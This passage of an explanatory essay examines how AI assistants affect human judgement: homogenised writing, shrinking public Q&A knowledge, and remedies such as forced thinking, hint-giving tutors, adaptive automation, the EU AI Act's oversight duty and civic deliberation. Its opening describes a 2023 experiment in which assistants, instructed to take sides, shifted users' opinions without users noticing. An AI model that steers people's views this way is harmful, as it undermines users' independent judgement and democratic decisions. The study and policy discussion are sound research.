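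Whether a population's opinions converge depends on whether its assistants lean the same way. In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants moved their users' opinions in opposite directions, so a country with several differently biased assistants could become more divided. If a third of voters used one assistant and the 10-point shift held, support for a proposal would move by about 3 points, enough to decide a close referendum. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same possibility. But the researchers in the 2023 experiment had told their assistants to take sides, and ordinary products usually don't have such instructions. This influence also differs from the chatbot persuasion described earlier, because users are writing and may mistake the assistant's argument for their own.

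Spiro studied forecasts on Metaculus, a site where people predict public events. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said. They did, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect, because the study had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when probably few people were using chatbots for forecasting. Skilled forecasters are also among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

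A group may hear fewer arguments even if its members' opinions don't converge. *Reactive Writers* (2026), an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote without one. Covering fewer topics doesn't necessarily mean holding milder views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), British readers thought people who had written with AI held more extreme opinions and were more confident in them. The writers disliked the idea that AI might distort their views but passed up chances to correct the text.

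If 100 residents use the same assistant to write to the council about a bus lane, and all give the same three reasons, the councillors can't tell whether the residents thought of those reasons themselves or the software suggested them. The same problem could affect any office that reads letters from the public.

### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known evidence that individuals can gain while a group loses variety comes from a study of short stories. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. The published data cover 293 stories and 600 evaluators, who rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative. These stories were also more similar to one another. According to a University of Exeter release, *AI found to boost individual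 creativity*, writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which may reduce variety further.

Other research mostly agrees about controlled tasks. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding by Moon, Green and Kushlev that a human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as one by GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, so the result shows what happens when people hand over the whole task. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study of science by Hao and colleagues, which found that researchers who used AI published more and received more citations while the range of topics shrank.

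The trade-off may come from giving everyone the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment by having the model write plots in the voices of 10 different characters. Stories written with these plots were as varied as stories people wrote alone. This is encouraging for designers, but most people use an assistant with its default settings.

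Work produced outside the laboratory also shows less sameness than the experiments would suggest. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to programming contests between 2019 and mid-2026 became more alike in its wording, but he found no evidence that the programmers' approaches did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that vocabulary widened over 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Shared phrases became more common, but the rise began before ChatGPT was released. The claim that all models sound alike is also in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a well-known finding that 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, gave answers in only two main clusters, and concludes that several lines of evidence undercut it.

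Burtch's distinction between wording and ideas matters for public debate because a hundred letters in the same style can still contain different objections to a bus lane. None of these studies measured whether civic arguments in real debates have become less varied.

### The shared stock of knowledge

A group also depends on knowledge that its members leave for one another. When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming problems, the answer stays there for anyone who has the same problem later. If she asks a chatbot, she may get an answer faster, but other people can't find it later.

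Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discusses a model of this process by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In the model, a person who works something out learns what they need for their own situation and also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. If an AI tells them what they need, they have no reason to make the effort, and general knowledge loses their contribution. If people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge can shrink until everyone is worse off, and beyond some point a more accurate AI makes this worse. Kallel stresses that this collapse is a possibility in the model, not a forecast, and that better ways of collecting verified human knowledge could prevent it.

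Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, so a general loss of interest in such sites is unlikely to have been the cause. Experienced users also posted less, so the decline was not limited to beginners' repeated questions.

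Burtch, Lee and Chen found in a 2024 study that questions on Stack Overflow fell most on topics that ChatGPT handled well, while programming communities on Reddit showed no decline. They suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities, where people come partly for the company. If so, a tenants' forum where neighbours know one another may survive chatbots better than an anonymous site that only answers questions.

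The evidence on Wikipedia is milder. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) compared 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in visits or edits, although visits grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, and partly blamed AI answers that save people a visit. That figure measures page views, not contributions, but fewer readers may eventually mean fewer volunteers, since editors usually start as readers.

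### Sharing facts without sharing verdicts

Millions of people share Wikipedia as a source, and few would say that it makes public debate worse. People who start from the same facts can spend a meeting deciding what to do about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation in much the same way. When members of a group share their sources, their judgements become more alike, but each member also draws on more information than before.

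Agreement after a discussion is therefore not a bad sign in itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups discussed policies such as police use of facial recognition. The gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed under every condition, and it narrowed most among people who had prepared by answering an AI's questions about their views. Group members had heard one another's reasons, unlike voters who each copy the same chatbot on their own.

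The residents in the first example would lose little if they all read the same accurate traffic counts and judged the bus lane for themselves, but they would lose more if they all asked the same assistant whether to vote yes. These two uses are hard to separate in practice, because an assistant that summarises the traffic counts also selects which ones to include.

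## What helps people keep the ability to judge for themselves?

The best-tested remedy is an AI tool that gives hints and withholds answers, though researchers have tried it mostly on school maths. Designs that make people think before they see advice reduce errors in the laboratory, but researchers don't know whether people judge better once the tool is gone. Practice in public life, through assemblies or schools, seems to have longer-lasting effects, but the studies mostly measured whether people voted, not how well they chose. The main legal duty to have a person oversee the software doesn't apply yet, so there is almost no evidence on its effects.

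### Thinking before seeing the advice

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the same idea on AI advice and called such designs cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 American crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misread one photograph in four. Some participants saw its advice immediately, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

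| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48 percent of the time if they had to think first. The three designs that made people think first gave similar results.

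Forced thinking raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong but by only one point overall, so people probably did a little worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they answered 67 percent of those questions correctly with forced thinking and 72 percent without it. At those rates, forced thinking makes people more accurate only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an assistant that errs 2 percent of the time, it would make them less accurate. It might still be worthwhile if it preserved their own skill, but the researchers didn't measure that.

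Participants' dislike of the extra effort is often overstated. They found the forced-thinking versions of the system more complex, but they didn't find the task harder, and they were not significantly less willing to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5). Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that they disliked the interventions, but the main evidence for this is a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a version more did worse when the AI was wrong.

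Friction could still drive people away. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told the magazine that doctors and lawyers may accept it, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand effort. An agency can build the extra step into its officials' software, but a voter who dislikes it can open another chatbot. Friction may also help some people more than others. On the harder measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly.

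The kind of prompt matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. People who first answered questions about a plan's hidden assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered what-if questions, but not significantly less often than people who answered no questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so a company that chose prompts by user ratings might pick the less effective ones. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse.

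### Hints in place of answers

Several studies found that people who ask an AI for hints do better afterwards than people who ask for answers, but the participants chose what to ask for, as the hint-seekers did in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found something similar in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Those who put their thinking into words did better later without AI, and those who asked for solutions did worse, but this may be because better players talk to an assistant differently.

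Other researchers tested hints in randomised experiments. In the Turkish classroom experiment, the tutor that withheld answers avoided the plain chatbot's harm but brought no gain over books and notes. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, set to coach students rather than give answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Khan Academy's exercises bring similar gains without AI, so the tutor itself may have added little. The median student also messaged it on only a third of practice days.

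A tutor that steps in without being asked avoids this problem. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) asked 400 adults to write equations for three fencing problems, such as a dog yard with a gate. After a mistake, some participants saw the correct answer, others read an explanation, and a quarter had to chat with an AI tutor that asked simpler questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies. The tutor led them to the correct equation after 64 percent of their mistakes.

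On a test without the tutor, these people scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations, but only on the types of problem they had practised. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. They also spent about 13 minutes on the session, compared with 7 for the others, who might have done as well with six more minutes of practice. Despite the extra effort, they found the session less frustrating than the others did. People may accept extra effort more readily if it ends in success.

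The test came straight after practice. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested students again after a delay. Students did best when AI help was part of a routine that aimed for three correct answers in a row, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) argue that every system that mediates human thinking should support effort in this way. Their evidence is 49 students' essays about AI, but DemocracyNext sorts deliberation tools on much the same principle. The principle is harder to apply to politics because the maths tutors had the right answer to work from. Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation, and it steered people towards it. A tutor that steered a voter towards the "correct" vote on rent control would be persuading her. A civic version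 could ask her which effects of rent control matter to her and point out any she had overlooked, but the company that built it could still slant which effects it raised.

### Handing the task back

People can also practise by periodically doing the task without the machine. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. During the first 40 minutes they missed many of its failures. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. Handing the task back only to those who had been monitoring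 poorly also worked.

This approach, called adaptive automation, takes little time if ten minutes is enough. But the experiment tested how well people monitored a machine, not how well they could do its job, so it is evidence that the approach reduces complacency rather than deskilling. It also didn't measure whether the benefit lasted into the following week.

Aviation regulators worry about pilots' manual flying skills. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, for instance when their workload is low. It cited an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert is advisory, and it rests on that analysis and professional judgement rather than a trial.

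Pilots may need to practise the thinking involved in flying more than flying by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, graded 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Without earlier scores, the researchers couldn't show that the pilots had once been better. If officials are similar, typing up a decision by hand once a month will do little to preserve a caseworker's judgement. She would need to read a whole file and settle on her reasons before opening the software's summary.

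The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason for caution about rotation. After the clinics installed the software, doctors still did nearly half their examinations without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, that much unaided practice didn't prevent the loss.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. They haven't tested either, but planted errors would at least measure how often reviewers miss mistakes. If an agency planted ten a month, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing five or more, while one who catches half would have a 62 percent chance. The agency would have to remove the planted cases before sending any letters. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring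 to judge staff performance.

Working unaided is slower, and it is also less accurate if the tool is better than the person. A hospital that switches off its detection software one day a week may miss growths it would otherwise have found, harming the patients seen that day. Airlines reduce this problem by having pilots practise in simulators, and a benefits agency could have its staff practise on closed cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

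### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding benefit claims and screening job applicants. General chatbots and ordinary feeds don't normally count, so these duties are more relevant to officials than to voters.

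Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

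Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks duties like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. The promise of a human check then makes faulty or controversial software look acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have had to reject. When the software causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the software.

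Some of the evidence supports him. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so telling overseers to stay aware of it may achieve little. Dutch officials reviewed childcare benefit claims as a human check, but they weren't given reasons for the risk scores. Overseers also don't practise making decisions by watching software, and Article 14 doesn't require them to decide cases unaided.

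People catch an automated system's errors when they have their own information, as the Allegheny County hotline staff did. Removing people from decisions can make the results worse, as it did when Robodebt replaced staff checks with income averaging. A legal duty to provide human review also gives courts something to enforce, as when drivers challenged Uber's human review in Amsterdam.

Much of this reply is compatible with Green's view, since he isn't proposing to remove people from decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite his work and conclude that organisations should make oversight easier to do well, for example by giving it to people who don't benefit from approving the output. The disagreement is mainly about what would happen without a duty of human oversight. If a government would have bought the software anyway, a human check can only help. If the promise of a check is what persuades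 parliament to allow the software, the duty may cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Regulators could reduce this risk by reading "effectively" strictly and asking for the results of tests with planted errors, rather than the name of a person in charge.

### Practice in public life

Citizens' assemblies and civic education give people practice they might never have had, while the other remedies try to limit what people lose by using a tool. The strongest evidence that a single event can have lasting effects comes from America in One Room, which brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports that, when surveyed about a year later, participants differed significantly from a comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they actually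 voted. The paper attributes this to greater political engagement.

However, people could decline the invitation, so those who came may already have been more interested in politics. Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of such events in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (2023) and called the evidence for most long-term effects tentative. Tessler and colleagues are similarly cautious in their summary of the research. Jury service is better evidence that deliberation can raise turnout, because people don't choose to serve.

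Schools reach far more people than assemblies do. Democracy Prep, a network of American charter schools centred on civic education, admits students by lottery when it has too many applicants. *The Impact of Democracy Prep Public Schools on Civic Participation* (2018), a study by the policy research company Mathematica, used these lotteries to estimate that the schools raised voter registration by about 16 percentage points and voting by about 12. The lottery keeps the estimates from being skewed by keener families applying, but it can't separate the effect of the civic lessons from everything else the schools do differently.

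An even longer study suggests that lessons unrelated to politics may matter too. In *Childhood Skill Development and Adult Political Participation* (2017), the political scientist John Holbein matched voter records to a 20-year school experiment that taught children to control their impulses and get along with others. Those children were more likely to vote as adults.

These effects are all on participation. A former student who votes more often may still copy a chatbot's choices, and none of these researchers tested whether graduates or assembly members were better at checking a chatbot's answers. Assemblies are also much more expensive than school debates. An assembly has to pay for travel, experts and facilitators for a few hundred people at most, while a school can add a debate about a real local decision to lessons it already gives.

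### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The ranking below goes by how well studies show that people judge better for themselves afterwards, without the tool.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hints in place of answers | Random assignment and unassisted tests, in schools and online | Nearly all maths, with small or no gains over ordinary practice |
| 2 | Assemblies, juries and civic education | Changes in real voting, one to 20 years later | Turnout, not quality of judgement |
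| 3 | Forced thinking | Random assignment, with fewer people following wrong advice | Laboratory tasks only, with no test after the tool is gone |
| 4 | Returning tasks at intervals | One simulator experiment on monitoring, plus aviation guidance | The experiment didn't test the skill itself |
| 5 | Legal duty to oversee | Officials who caught faulty scores without such a duty | Article 14 doesn't apply yet |

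Direct experimental support for both adaptive automation and forced thinking comes only from laboratory tasks, although airlines already encourage manual flying. These tasks are usually short. In the 74 studies of people working with AI that Berger and colleagues re-examined, participants typically attended one session and judged a median of 30 cases. A caseworker might judge that many every week for years.

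Hints rank above civic practice here only because researchers gave people problems to solve alone after receiving hints. Researchers could do the same with assembly members. If the aim were to get more people to vote, civic practice would rank first.
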